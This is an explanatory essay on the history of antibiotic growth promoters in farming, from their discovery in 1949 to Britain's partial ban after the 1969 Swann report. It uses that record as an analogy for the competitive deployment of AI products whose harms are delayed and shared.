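# Competitive adoption of technologies with delayed, shared harms: the farm antibiotic record and AI deployment

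## Antibiotics in animal feed and the problem of delayed, shared costs

An antibiotic is a drug that kills bacteria or stops their growth. Moulds and soil bacteria make many antibiotics naturally, which helps them hold off rival bacteria. Penicillin came from a mould that contaminated a dish in Alexander Fleming's laboratory in 1928, and by the end of the Second World War doctors were treating large numbers of patients with it. In 1949 American researchers found by accident that small amounts of antibiotic in feed made healthy livestock grow faster, and from about 1950 farmers in one country after another adopted the practice.

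Antibiotics in feed benefited farmers immediately, but they also led to antibiotic resistance, the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to kill them or stop their growth. The harm from resistance came years later and fell mostly on people who had never raised livestock. This history interests people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies also compete to sell a technology with immediate benefits, while some of its suspected harms would build slowly and fall on others. Farm antibiotics provide more than seventy years of evidence on how such a situation can develop, including what regulators tried and how industry responded.

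A growth promoter is an antibiotic fed in low doses to healthy animals so that they gain weight faster or on less feed. Farmers also give antibiotics to treat sick animals and to prevent disease in healthy ones. The same drug in the same feed can serve either to promote growth or to prevent disease, which matters once the law forbids one purpose and permits the other. Many growth promoters, including penicillin, were also medically important antibiotics, meaning that doctors used them or closely related drugs to treat people.

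### How resistance arises and spreads

In any large population of bacteria, a few cells withstand a given drug better than the rest. Some have a chance mutation, and others carry a resistance gene far older than medicine, since the microbes that make antibiotics need such genes to survive their own product. In a process called selection, the drug kills or slows the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

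Even a low dose of antibiotic in feed is enough to make resistant bacteria common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bacterium in a million in a pig's gut is resistant, and that the drug slows susceptible bacteria only enough that they double nine times while resistant ones double ten times. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria then doubles every ten generations. Twenty such doublings multiply it by about a million, so after 200 generations half the population is resistant. At three generations a day, this takes a little over two months, during which the pig looks healthy.

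Low doses also let resistance build in steps. Mutations in a bacterium's own DNA usually bring weak resistance first, and strong resistance only after several have accumulated (Hoelzer, Wong and colleagues, 2017, *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks*). Bacteria with weak resistance survive the low doses used to promote growth and can mutate again, whereas a full dose tends to kill them.

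Resistance sometimes fades after farmers stop using an antibiotic, because resistant bacteria often grow slightly more slowly and susceptible strains can outcompete them once the drug is gone. But this disadvantage can be very small, and further mutations can remove it. Hoelzer and colleagues warn that stopping the drug may not be enough to return resistance to its earlier level.

Resistance spreads by descent and by gene transfer. When a resistant bacterium divides, its offspring inherit the trait. In gene transfer, a bacterium acquires the trait from a neighbour, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can pass even between different species. A plasmid can make a bacterium strongly resistant in a single step.

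Resistant strains bred on a farm reach people through meat, through contact with animals and probably through manure that washes off the land. Some of these strains seem to spread poorly from person to person, which would limit the damage if bacteria could only inherit resistance. But bacteria can also pass resistance genes to each other on plasmids. A harmless bacterium from a chicken's gut can pass its plasmid to a harmless bacterium in a human gut, and from there the plasmid can move into a species that causes disease. The resistance gene can then persist even if the original farm strain dies out.

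A single plasmid often carries several resistance genes, so feeding animals one drug can also multiply bacteria that resist a second drug never used on the farm. The feeding decision can lead to a resistant infection in a hospital patient who never ate the farm's meat or lived near it.

### The death toll

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that antibiotic resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021, with a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.28 million. This is the number of deaths that would have been avoided if drugs could still have treated every resistant infection. A larger figure, 4.71 million deaths "associated with" resistance, includes the 1.14 million and counts the deaths that would have been avoided if the resistant infections had never happened. The paper forecasts that the smaller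 figure will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

These figures are modelled estimates, including for countries that have no data. The World Health Organization (WHO) was still using the 2021 figures when it issued a warning in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The estimates may be too low. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026), from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models had suggested.

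The usual figure for the United States is 50,800 deaths a year, from the 2026 update of the *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Report* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. This total includes deaths from *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotic use helps to bring on but that is not typically resistant itself. Without those deaths, the toll from resistant infections is more than 39,000, according to *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026), published in IDSA Reporter by the Infectious Diseases Society of America. Both figures are based on 2023 data.

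This distinction is easy to miss. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), from the advocacy group Farm Forward, attributes all 50,800 deaths to drug-resistant germs. *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US* (2026), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, gives the figure alongside the 35,000 deaths in CDC's 2019 report, which suggests a rise of almost half. But the 35,000 excluded *C. difficile*, and CDC's 2019 total with it was more than 48,000. CDC has since changed its data and methods so much that it advises against comparing the two reports for nearly every germ on the list, and the CIDRAP article includes this warning.

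Scientists and industry still dispute how much of this toll comes from farms. The totals can't be used to settle the question because the 19 threats in CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats* include both infections that people mostly catch from food, such as *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, and infections that spread mostly between people, such as gonorrhoea and tuberculosis.

### Four properties of a delayed, shared harm

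A delayed, shared harm appears years after the act that causes it and falls mostly on people other than those who caused it. Farm antibiotics cause this kind of harm because of four properties, each of which makes the harm harder to control.

A farmer who uses antibiotics as growth promoters gets heavier animals or a smaller feed bill within the season, and keeps the extra money.

The harm from antibiotic use is delayed. Penicillin-resistant infections appeared in hospitals within a few years of the drug's introduction, but they did not become common elsewhere until well into the 1960s. By then a whole industry had organised around cheap antibiotics.

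The harm is also spread thinly over many people. Suppose a batch of medicated feed earns the farmer $100 and eventually does $1,000 of damage, shared equally among a million people. The farmer's own share of the damage is a tenth of a cent. In general, if the gain is *g* and the total damage *c* is shared equally among *n* people, feeding the drug pays the farmer whenever *g* is greater than *c*/*n*, even if *c* is many times *g*. A farmer who abstains also has to compete with neighbours who keep using the drug and sell their meat for less.

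In human medicine, as in farming, the harm from antibiotic resistance is spread so thinly that nobody could notice the effect of a single prescription or bag of feed. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries. They estimated that if people everywhere cut their antibiotic use by 10%, about 38,000 fewer would die of resistance each year. That is a lot of lives, but only half a percent of all deaths from bacterial disease, and saving them would require restraint by a large part of humanity. The estimate is rough because it rests on correlations between countries.

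Last, the harm is hard to trace to one user. Between 2017 and 2019, a multidrug-resistant strain of *Salmonella* in raw turkey made 358 people ill in 42 US states and Washington, D.C. This was a relatively easy case to investigate because it involved one germ and one kind of meat, and there was a formal investigation. Even so, according to Farm Forward, investigators found the strain in meat from 38 plants and concluded that it was widespread in the turkey industry.

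Better tracing of resistant infections would not fully settle who is to blame, because part of the difficulty is logical. Hoelzer and colleagues point out that a resistant infection often needs several causes together, such as exposure to a drug and contact with a bacterium that carries the right plasmid. Removing either cause would prevent the infection, so the whole case can be attributed to each. Shares of blame calculated this way need not add up to 100%, so every user of antibiotics can blame someone else.

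### An earlier comparison with AI

At the end of his Nobel lecture in 1945, Alexander Fleming imagined a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. He warned that a buyer who knew no better might take too small a dose, and that the bacteria that survived it would become resistant. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Harlan Stewart, 2023), a study for the research group AI Impacts, treats that warning as a possible precedent for warnings about advanced AI. It compares the two cases on five features: timing, novelty, scientific concern, the complexity of the prediction, and feedback, meaning the chance to learn from mistakes along the way.

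The two cases look similar in timing. Doctors had already seen resistant infections in 1942, during the early trials of penicillin, but Fleming's warning still came at least twenty years before the crisis. Stewart places that crisis in the late 1960s, when more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, resisted penicillin and the discovery of new antibiotics was slowing. Stewart thinks this notice is comparable to that for AI, where organised concern goes back to about 2006, though resistance grew gradually over decades and AI risk may not.

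Fleming's prediction was also moderately complex, because he had to foresee plentiful supply, oral penicillin (which went on sale in 1951), and patients who would misuse it. One physician wrote in 1944 that the need for injections would largely prevent the problem. The danger was of a new kind, because it came from taking too little of a drug and harmed the public instead of the patient. Stewart judges AI risk to be newer still and harder to predict, and the theory behind it to be less established than natural selection.

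Stewart thinks the larger differences are in scientific concern and feedback. In 1947, the British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists about controlling the sale of penicillin, and all four agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous. In a 2022 survey, 18% of machine learning experts called the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, either unreal or unimportant. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because four scientists are a small sample and most of the researchers surveyed in 2022 did not dismiss the problem. The agreement in the 1940s also did not produce much research, and interest fell further in the 1950s, possibly because drug companies kept finding new antibiotics.

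Scientists could get feedback on resistance in the laboratory by breeding resistant bacteria, but they had very little from outside it. Stewart found no study from before 1957 of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals. Stewart still concludes that feedback was good enough for policymakers to avoid a worst case for several decades. That is hard to check, since nobody knows what the worst case would have been, and even if they did avoid it, resistance kills more than a million people a year.

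Fleming's side won the early argument. Britain put penicillin sales under control in 1947, and by 1953 antibiotics were prescription-only in the United States. Yet American regulators licensed antibiotic feeds in 1951, and Parliament amended its law to allow them in 1953, although members seem to have known the risk. Experts had warned in 1947 specifically about small quantities consumed over a long period, which is roughly how antibiotics are fed to animals to promote growth. Stewart offers three possible explanations without choosing between them: a sound weighing of risks and benefits, a bad forecast, or short-term money winning over long-term risk.

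Stewart's study is mainly about the 1940s and has only a few paragraphs on antibiotic use on farms. Its discussion of AI covers superhuman systems but not the slower harms from products already in daily use. Stewart acknowledges that the lessons are uncertain.

The decades after 1953 are more useful for learning how to respond to a harm of this kind. Some governments began monitoring resistant bacteria. Some banned growth promoters before anyone had proved harm to people, while others tried and failed to ban them, or asked companies to stop voluntarily. Farmers, feed makers and drug companies fought many of these measures. We can therefore use this record to test whether monitoring produced evidence early enough to be useful, whether bans reduced antibiotic use or only changed the stated reason for it, and which responses to industry opposition worked.

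## How growth promoters spread, 1949 to 1970

In the 1940s nutritionists knew that chickens and pigs grew faster on feed containing fishmeal, liver extract or even manure than on maize and soybeans alone, but they didn't know why. They called the missing ingredient the animal protein factor. In 1948 researchers at the drug companies Merck and Glaxo, among others, isolated vitamin B12 and identified it as the factor. Merck also found that the microbe it grew to make the antibiotic streptomycin produced B12. Much of the vitamin stayed in the fermentation waste after the company extracted the drug, so Merck could sell the waste as feed.

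Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad, of the American firm Lederle Laboratories, wanted to know whether Lederle could do the same with waste from its own antibiotic, aureomycin. *Pyrrhic Progress* (Kirchhelle, 2020) recounts that over Christmas 1948 they fed chicks a deliberately poor diet, three-quarters soybean meal, and added the sterilised microbe that makes aureomycin. These chicks outgrew others that got pure B12, so the vitamin couldn't fully explain their growth. Lederle needed the microbe to make medicine and refused to supply more, so the two men used residue from the purification process and at one point dug waste out of the company dump. Researchers elsewhere, testing unmarked samples, reported faster growth in other species and less diarrhoea in pigs.

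In 1946, a team at the University of Wisconsin found that chicks grew faster when given streptomycin and a second antibacterial drug. The team had expected the drugs to sterilise the gut and stunt growth, and did not see the practical use of the result. Jukes and Stokstad, who worked for a company with a great deal of antibiotic waste, announced the "antibiotic growth effect" in 1950.

Farmers bought antibiotic feed despite thin evidence that it promoted growth. Kirchhelle notes that the early trials were short, used few animals and produced too little data to test for statistical significance, and that researchers in other countries could not always reproduce the results.

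### How fast farmers took it up

Lederle sold the waste without waiting for a licence, avoiding review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, by marketing it as animal protein factor with an additional, vaguely described growth factor. Jukes later recalled "tankcars of brine" going to feed merchants, who repackaged the contents. Lederle did not measure how much aureomycin or B12 the merchants were getting. Supplies ran so short that a Nebraska senator complained that Iowa was getting all of it. The FDA licensed antibiotic feeds in 1951 and initially recommended up to 50 grams of antibiotic per ton.

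Total US antibiotic output rose from 690 tonnes in 1951 to 7,670 tonnes in 1970, according to the National Academies' *The Use of Antimicrobial Agents*. Output for animal feed and other non-medicinal uses rose from 110 to 3,310 tonnes, or from 16% of the total to 43%. It grew almost 20% a year, compared with about 11% for medicinal uses. These figures are only a rough guide to what farms used, because they exclude sulfonamides, an older group of synthetic drugs that farmers also put in feed, and count drugs for sick farm animals as medicinal.

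Antibiotic use spread fastest among the animals that farmers kept most crowded. Around 1955, according to Kirchhelle, 93% of American poultry feed manufacturers and 60% of pig feed manufacturers added antibiotics, but only 4% of beef cattle feed manufacturers did. Most beef cattle still grazed. By 1962, an estimated 99% of US poultry, 90% of pigs and 30% of beef cattle were eating antibiotics.

West Germany licensed growth promoters in 1951, Britain in 1953, the Netherlands in 1954 and France in 1955, all without requiring a vet's prescription. European farmers were often slower to adopt them. In West Germany, many of the new post-war farms were no bigger than ten hectares and did not specialise in livestock (Kirchhelle 2016, *Toxic confusion*). Use grew as farmers moved into intensive meat production, and by 1966 the agriculture minister estimated that 80% of mixed feeds for young pigs,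 veal calves and poultry contained antibiotics. In Britain, early demand was disappointing because many farmers kept pigs outdoors and could buy cheap B12 from the fishing industry. Even so, up to half of British pigs were eating antibiotics by 1958.

### The British debate of 1953

The Penicillin Act of 1947 hindered the use of antibiotic feed in Britain. In 1953 the government introduced a short bill that tightened control over other risky medicines and, in a separate clause, let farmers feed penicillin to pigs and table poultry.

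Members of both houses of Parliament raised the danger of resistance, though not always clearly. Hansard (1953), the official record of Parliament, records that Lord Llewellin asked in the House of Lords whether someone who kept eating pork from treated pigs might find that penicillin had no effect "when it is most needed". The Earl of Onslow answered for the government that the quantity was too small to affect anyone who ate the meat. A week later, Hansard shows, a member of the House of Commons cited "famous experts" who thought antibiotics in feed could do more harm than good. The agriculture minister replied that this was a different question from the one on the order paper.

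The main Commons debate came in May. Iain Macleod, the health minister, opened by listing the dangers of using these drugs inexpertly, and the first was that "it is possible to produce resistant strains if the dosage be inadequate". A few minutes later he proposed feeding pigs between two and twenty parts of antibiotic per million. He doesn't seem to have connected this proposal with his warning about resistance. The risks he discussed for animal feed were that traces of the drug might harm people who ate the meat, and that people might extract penicillin from feed to sell on a black market.

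In the Hansard record of the debate, Barnett Stross, a doctor on the opposition side, argued that if pigs ate penicillin regularly, resistant bacteria would sooner or later thrive in them. Farmers would then lose the extra growth and, if the bacteria moved to people, "we may find ourselves in trouble". But Stross also said he welcomed the bill wholeheartedly. The junior agriculture minister who replied did not address resistant bacteria. He said that the danger to humans was considered non-existent, and that farmers had seen the American results and were anxious to start.

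The bill became law without amendment. In the last Commons debate, in July, Stross argued that countries dependent on imported food would have to grow more of their own as quickly as possible (Hansard). This was a serious argument, since Britain was still rationing meat. Macleod agreed, but said it was right to move rather cautiously with drugs whose effects were not always apparent at first.

Parliament had heard the essential argument, but the government's assurances were about drug residues in meat. A pig could be free of penicillin by slaughter and still carry penicillin-resistant bacteria. There was already evidence that low doses of antibiotics in feed bred resistant bacteria. In 1951 the Californian researchers Mortimer Starr and Donald Reynolds had fed turkeys 50 milligrams of streptomycin per kilogram of feed and found that the gut bacterium *E. coli* quickly became highly resistant.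 They warned that the birds might become a large reservoir of resistant germs that could infect people.

Experts also had a scientific reason to discount the danger. Kirchhelle explains in the West German study that experts in the 1950s thought bacteria inherited resistance only from their parents. They therefore expected a resistant strain to die out once it left the farm, so they could worry about resistance in hospitals and dismiss it on farms. The discovery of gene transfer undermined this reasoning, but it did not become central to the farm debate until the 1960s, when the feed was already in general use.

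### Cochrane's treadmill

Once some farmers had adopted antibiotics, the others faced pressure to follow that had little to do with how much they trusted the drug. Willard Cochrane, whom the farm policy group IATP identifies as the Kennedy administration's chief agricultural economist, called this kind of pressure a treadmill in 1958, when writing about farm technology in general.

The global agricultural assessment published by Weltagrarbericht describes how new methods spread among farmers. A few farmers adopt a method that lowers their costs. They are too few to affect the market price, so they make a windfall profit. Others copy them, total production rises and the price falls. Farmers who still use the old method now earn less for the same work, and must either adopt the new one or leave farming. The process repeats with the next invention. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), a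 Canadian policy paper, adds that prices decline over the long run because supply generally grows faster than demand.

American meat production in these decades largely fits this pattern. Farm prices fell after the Korean War, and the number of US farms dropped from 3.7 million in 1959 to 2.7 million in 1969, while the average farm grew from 303 acres to 390. According to the National Research Council's *Antibiotics In Animal Feeds* (1980), chicken and egg prices had until very recently been about the same as 25 years earlier, before allowing for inflation. In real terms they had fallen far, and most of the benefit of cheaper production had gone to shoppers. Antibiotics don't explain all of this, since farmers were also buying better breeds, housing, vaccines and feed.

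This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentives. Suppose an antibiotic saves a farm $2 a pig after the cost of the drug, and each treated pig causes $4 of harm 30 years later, spread so widely that the farm's own share is negligible. Suppose also that once every farm uses the drug, competition lowers the price of a pig by the full $2. The table shows the change in the farm's profit per pig from before the drug existed.

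| Situation | Farm using the drug | Farm not using it |
|---|---|---|
| A few farms use it and the price holds | +$2 | $0 |
| Nearly all farms use it and the price falls by $2 | $0 | −$2 |
| A ban binds every seller and the price recovers | No such farm | $0 |
| A ban binds local farms, but untaxed imports from users keep the price down | $0 (abroad) | −$2 |

When nearly all farms use the drug, none of them makes extra money from it, but a farm that stops alone loses $2 a pig. The same predicament appears in models of AI races. Even a farmer who cares a great deal about resistance, and would gladly give up a windfall to prevent it, would find it much harder to sell every pig at a loss.

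A rule that binds every seller removes this penalty. Shoppers pay $2 more for a pig, and no farm loses sales to a rival by giving up the drug. This is one reason farmers may support a ban, as Swedish farmers eventually did. But farms lose this protection if shops can import meat from countries that still allow the drug. Local farms must then compete with cheaper meat while their own costs stay higher, and the harm continues abroad.

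### Why a planner might also say yes

In this example, a single authority looking after everyone would have refused the drug only if it cared enough about the future, so competition may not be the whole problem.

Economists usually count a future cost at less than its face value, because money set aside today can grow in the meantime. At 5% interest a year, $0.93 grows to $4 in 30 years. A planner who discounts at 5% therefore counts the $4 harm as $0.93 today, which is less than the immediate saving of $2, and adopts the drug. At 2% the same harm counts as $2.21, and the planner rejects the drug. The planner is indifferent when *g*(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *c*, where *g* is the gain, *r* is the annual discount rate, *t* is the delay in years and *c* is the harm. Here the $2 saving has to double in 30 years to equal the harm, so the break-even rate is about 2.3%.

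Either sharing or delay is thus enough by itself to make farms adopt. If the harm came at once but fell on everyone, a planner would reject a $2 gain that caused $4 of harm, but each farm would still adopt because others bore nearly all the cost. If the harm fell entirely on the farm that caused it but came after 30 years, a farmer discounting at 5% a year would still adopt, because the $4 would count as only $0.93. A tax that charged each farm for the harm it caused would fix the sharing problem, but it would not fix the delay problem if the government set the tax at $0.93.

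The calculation assumes that the planner knows both the size of the harm and its date, but nobody in 1953 could have known either. It also treats the harm as money, although much of it is people dying of infections. Whether a death in 30 years should count for less than a death today is a moral question that can't be settled by choosing an interest rate.

### Farm antibiotics without a market

The Soviet bloc provides a rough test of how much market competition mattered, because its farms did not set prices or drive each other out of business. Its governments could have refused the drugs without any farm losing customers.

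Soviet bloc governments adopted growth promoters about a decade after the United States. From the late 1950s, they built factories to make feed supplements from antibiotics and vitamin B12. Romania began building one at Iași in 1958 with Soviet engineers' help. In 1959, Bulgaria started work on a plant at Peshtera intended to produce 200 tons of supplement a year. That same year, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* announced that antibiotics would help overcome bottlenecks in livestock production. East Germany introduced growth promoters at about the same time and later made antibiotics a compulsory ingredient of feed for meat chickens.

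Planners wanted more meat, fewer farm workers and more exports, and they feared that higher food prices would cause unrest. Scientists in the bloc discussed resistance, but this led to no restrictions on growth promoters. Adoption therefore did not require market competition. The Soviet case fits the planner in the example fairly well, since officials got credit for each year's meat production and were unlikely to answer for infections decades later.

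The Soviet record is an imperfect test, though. Reliable figures on how much the bloc used are hard to find, and drug shortages may explain part of the delay. The planners were also competing, because both sides in the Cold War treated meat consumption as a measure of success. And they were copying a practice that profit-seeking American companies had discovered and developed, so the Soviet record doesn't show whether anyone would have fed antibiotics to healthy pigs without drug companies.

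### Salesmen and cheap food

Drug companies probably did more than the treadmill to start the use of growth promoters. In 1951, a year after Lederle's announcement, the United States already used 110 tonnes of antibiotics in feed and for other non-medicinal purposes. Farm incomes had risen strongly during the Second World War, and the Korean War was keeping prices up, so farmers were adopting out of hope more than fear. They also saw a lot of advertising. One company promised to turn a "scrawny runt" into a "husky hog" in 81 days, and another sold an unspecified mixture of "miracle antibiotics" for farmers who did not want to rely on just one.

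Companies sold these products directly to American farmers, who could buy them without a vet. Jukes remembered that Lederle's own veterinarians strongly opposed selling farmers pure aureomycin, but the company's president supported it. In West Germany, American manufacturers sold production licences to local firms, and the US High Commission promoted American farming methods.

Government food policy also encouraged adoption. Britain wanted to save imported feed, and West Germany wanted to recover from a winter in which average intake had fallen to 1,100 calories a day. The US government, by contrast, was buying up surplus food by the mid-1950s. It paid farmers to cut production, much as it had in the 1930s, but farmers who took land out of use had an incentive to get more from the land they kept. Teigen's *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, an economic model from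 the US Department of Agriculture, finds that policies designed to keep farmers in business lead more farms to adopt a new technology than the market can support. Some of them then leave farming after paying for the switch, and in the long run there are fewer farms, each making about the same profit as before.

Competition between farms does more to explain why the practice was so hard to abandon. By the 1960s prices already reflected the savings from the drug, and farmers had begun to rebuild their farms around it. The National Research Council describes how this happened in pig farming. Farmers used to wean piglets at eight to ten weeks. Large indoor farms brought this down to three or four so that each sow could breed again sooner, but the piglets lost the antibodies in their mother's milk just when they were most exposed to gut infections. Antibiotics helped make up for this. A farmer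 who gave them up would lose more than the original $2, because the barn, the breeding schedule and the loan that paid for them all depended on healthy piglets at high density.

### How much the drugs were worth

British tests before the 1953 law found that antibiotics made animals grow about 8% faster and use feed about 5% more efficiently. Stross told the Commons that these gains were worth about 10 shillings and sixpence a pig with penicillin and 18 shillings with aureomycin, though the minister would not confirm the figures. In West Germany, researchers estimated a gain of 17.50 to 27.50 marks per 100 kilograms of meat, and by 1968 experts estimated the national saving on feed at 300 to 400 million marks a year.

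*Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* (Dewulf, Joosten and colleagues, 2022) reports that early studies found productivity gains from growth promoters ranging from 1% to double digits, depending on breeding, feed and housing, but that the benefit on modern, well-managed farms is lower and perhaps negligible.

The most likely reason is that farms became cleaner and better run. Nobody fully understands how growth promoters work, but they seem to remove something that holds an animal back, such as a mild infection or harmful gut bacteria. If so, every improvement in hygiene, housing and nutrition would reduce the drugs' benefit. Stross pointed out in 1953 that perfectly healthy poultry got no benefit. The effect varied with conditions even when the drugs were most widely used. The National Research Council reported that cattle on feedlots gained about 5% on average, but that those in the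 dry American Southwest did not respond, so farmers there did not feed antibiotics continuously.

Two other explanations are possible. The first trials were so poor that some of the early gain may never have existed. Or the drug may have stopped working because gut bacteria became resistant, as Stross had predicted. The National Research Council's panel, which met in 1979, concluded that antibiotics had not become less effective over time. This counts against resistance as the main cause, at least for the first thirty years. It also counts slightly against the hygiene explanation, since farms had changed a great deal by then. But the panel looked mainly at American farms, many of which had used better management to crowd in more animals.

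If the drug saves $1 a pig instead of $2, the planner's break-even discount rate rises from 2.3% to about 4.7%. Once the saving drops below $0.93, even a planner who discounts at 5% should refuse the drug. The saving did not shrink equally for every farm. A farm with clean, modern housing might lose almost nothing by stopping, while one with old, crowded barns could still depend on the drug and would have good reason to fight a ban.

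## Britain's partial ban after the Swann report

In 1971 Britain stopped farmers from using penicillin and tetracyclines, which include aureomycin, as growth promoters. This was an early precautionary ban, imposed on evidence of risk before anyone had proved harm. Farmers had little reason to fight it, because vets could still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease in healthy animals. By 1996 British farms were using more than eight times as much of these drugs as in 1967.

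### Typing bacteria with viruses

Britain licensed antibiotic feed in 1953, when it had no laboratories that could measure the drugs in feed or food. Most of what officials later learned about resistance on farms came from the Public Health Laboratory Service (PHLS), a national network that identified bacteria by phage typing. Phages are viruses that infect only bacteria, and each kills only some strains of a species. A technician spreads a sample of bacteria over a dish, adds a drop of each phage from a standard set, and later notes which drops have killed the bacteria beneath them. Two samples killed by the same phages probably belong to the same strain, even if one came from a calf and the other from a hospital patient.

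Herbert Williams Smith, a veterinary researcher who had briefly worked for the PHLS, used the method on farms. Kirchhelle's *Swann Song* (2018), a history of British policy on farm antibiotics, describes the results Williams Smith published in 1960. Of 160 pigs on tetracycline feed, 67% carried tetracycline-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Of 50 people who looked after medicated chickens, 30% carried penicillin-resistant strains and 14% carried tetracycline-resistant ones. Phage typing showed that the people and the animals mostly carried the same strains.

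In an earlier study, Williams Smith and a colleague had struggled to find comparison farms that did not use antibiotics. Farmers had adopted the drugs so fast that the harm was already becoming harder to measure.

### The Netherthorpe report of 1962

In 1960 Britain's agricultural and medical research councils set up a joint committee on antibiotics in feed. Its chairman, Lord Netherthorpe, had just retired as president of the National Farmers' Union. The scientific subcommittee soon split, with most of the medical and veterinary experts against growth promoters and the agricultural scientists for them.

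Williams Smith presented the evidence on resistance. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, asked for conclusive proof that resistant bacteria on farms had done harm, and Williams Smith admitted there was none. This put the burden of proof on the critics. The bacteriologist James Howie then offered members three options: ban antibiotics in feed, change nothing, or permit them generally. Kirchhelle argues that this list made the existing rules look like the moderate choice. The farmers' union had meanwhile submitted statements from one farmer who admitted illegally feeding antibiotics to breeding pigs and another who knew of high doses given to make up for bad husbandry.

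The committee's 1962 report endorsed growth promoters for pigs and poultry and recommended allowing them for calves too. The medical side won one concession, a rule that regulators should license new antibiotics as growth promoters only if neither doctors nor vets needed them. The rule made sense under the theory of the time, that bacteria inherit resistance only from their parents. Companies would develop harmless growth promoters, farmers would gradually switch to them, and resistance to penicillin would fade.

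### Anderson and Type 29

E. S. Anderson, who ran the PHLS's reference laboratory for gut bacteria, supplied much of the evidence that Braude had asked for. From 1961 Anderson's team tracked resistance in *Salmonella typhimurium*, a cause of food poisoning, and saw one phage type, Type 29, become dominant. The table gives the team's figures for November to April of each year.

| Winter | Type 29 among all *S. typhimurium* samples | Resistant among Type 29 from animals | Resistant among Type 29 from people |
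|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | 9 of 882 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 1962–63 | 6 of 926 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 1963–64 | 91 of 825 | 76 of 80 | 11 of 11 |
| 1964–65 | 800 of 2,109 | 638 of 649 | 146 of 151 |

Type 29 rose from 1% of samples to 38%, and resistance in the strain went from absent to almost universal. Some of the increase in samples may reflect vets and doctors sending in more of them once they were looking for the strain, but that would not explain the rise in resistance.

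Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to a single calf dealer in Sussex. Dairy farms in the west of England had previously slaughtered male calves at birth, but had recently begun selling them for fattening in the grain-growing east, often at less than a week old. Many fell ill on the way. The dealer sold calves with six-week feeding kits that contained many of the antibiotics Type 29 resisted, and officials had no legal power to stop this.

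A matching phage type does not show which way a strain travelled, since people can infect calves too. Anderson had better evidence of the direction, because many of the Type 29 samples also resisted furazolidone, a drug that only vets used, so this resistance had almost certainly developed in animals. Six people died in the outbreak, according to *"Swann song" for routine antibiotic use, 50 years on?* (2019), a report by the Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics, a coalition that campaigns against the overuse of antibiotics on farms.

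Anderson also undermined the theory behind the 1962 report. In 1965 he and Naomi Datta showed in the *Lancet* that *Salmonella* could pass resistance to susceptible bacteria, including *E. coli*. Type 29 carried transferable resistance to streptomycin, sulfonamides and ampicillin. Anderson told the recalled Netherthorpe subcommittee that using any one of these drugs on such a strain preserved its resistance to the others.

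### What changed by 1969

In June 1965 the subcommittee asked Anderson what a dictator should do, and his answer included suspending all antibacterial drugs in feed, whether for growth or prevention. The subcommittee's draft report instead called for more research and reconfirmed the existing rules. Howie, by then director of the PHLS, withdrew his support for the draft, which forced another round of meetings. These produced a second report that called for a review of veterinary antibiotics. The Agricultural Research Council blocked its publication in January 1967, complaining that it was biased against vets.

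By then the dispute had become public. A national scandal over milk in 1962, the British edition of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1963 and Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* in 1964 had turned many people against factory farming and chemicals in food. Anderson cultivated journalists, and newspapers reported the warnings about resistant bacteria on "super-farms".

Late in 1967 a resistant strain of *E. coli* killed 15 infants in and around Middlesbrough, and about a year later another outbreak of resistant gastroenteritis killed 30 in two Manchester hospitals. A BBC programme linked the first deaths to farm antibiotics, though the evidence was thin. Anderson thought the strain might have come from either people or animals, and poor hospital hygiene had helped it spread. But the agriculture and health ministries, which had spent months arguing over who should investigate what, agreed they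 could delay no longer.

Anderson was kept off the new committee because the agriculture ministry worried that he would either make its findings look biased or publish a dissent. Michael Swann, a molecular biologist and the head of Edinburgh University, chaired the committee. Its other members were two agriculturalists, three vets and two medical scientists.

### What Swann recommended

The Swann committee's report of November 1969 concluded that farm antibiotics had already "caused harm to human health", and that the Type 29 outbreaks included deaths from bacteria made resistant by antibiotic use in animals. The committee could not quantify the danger, and in 1962 the same uncertainty had been a reason to leave the rules unchanged, but this time members refused to let a "cry for more research" delay action.

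The committee recommended that farmers use an antibiotic as a growth promoter only if it had economic value, had little or no use in treating people or animals, and did not make medical drugs less effective. Penicillin and the tetracyclines failed this test. Members thought farmers would lose nothing, because they could switch to virginiamycin, zinc bacitracin or bambermycin. They wanted to put tylosin on prescription, because bacteria that resisted it could also resist the medical drug erythromycin. They also wanted to stop companies advertising antibiotics to farmers.

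The committee's recommendations on preventive use conflicted with its reasoning. Members found it "hard to find any excuse in logic or in theory" for medicating healthy animals in case they fell ill. They also saw that no dose separates prevention from growth promotion, so the difference "depends on what is in the mind of the user". Yet they trusted the professional judgement of vets, who could earn a 50% markup on the drugs they sold, and left them free to prescribe penicillin and tetracyclines for prevention.

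This gap is especially odd because growth promoters had never been legal for calves. Farmers and dealers must have bred the resistant Type 29 by giving calves drugs for treatment or prevention, or by breaking the law. The ban that followed the Swann report covered growth promoters but not treatment or prevention, which was more likely to have caused the outbreak.

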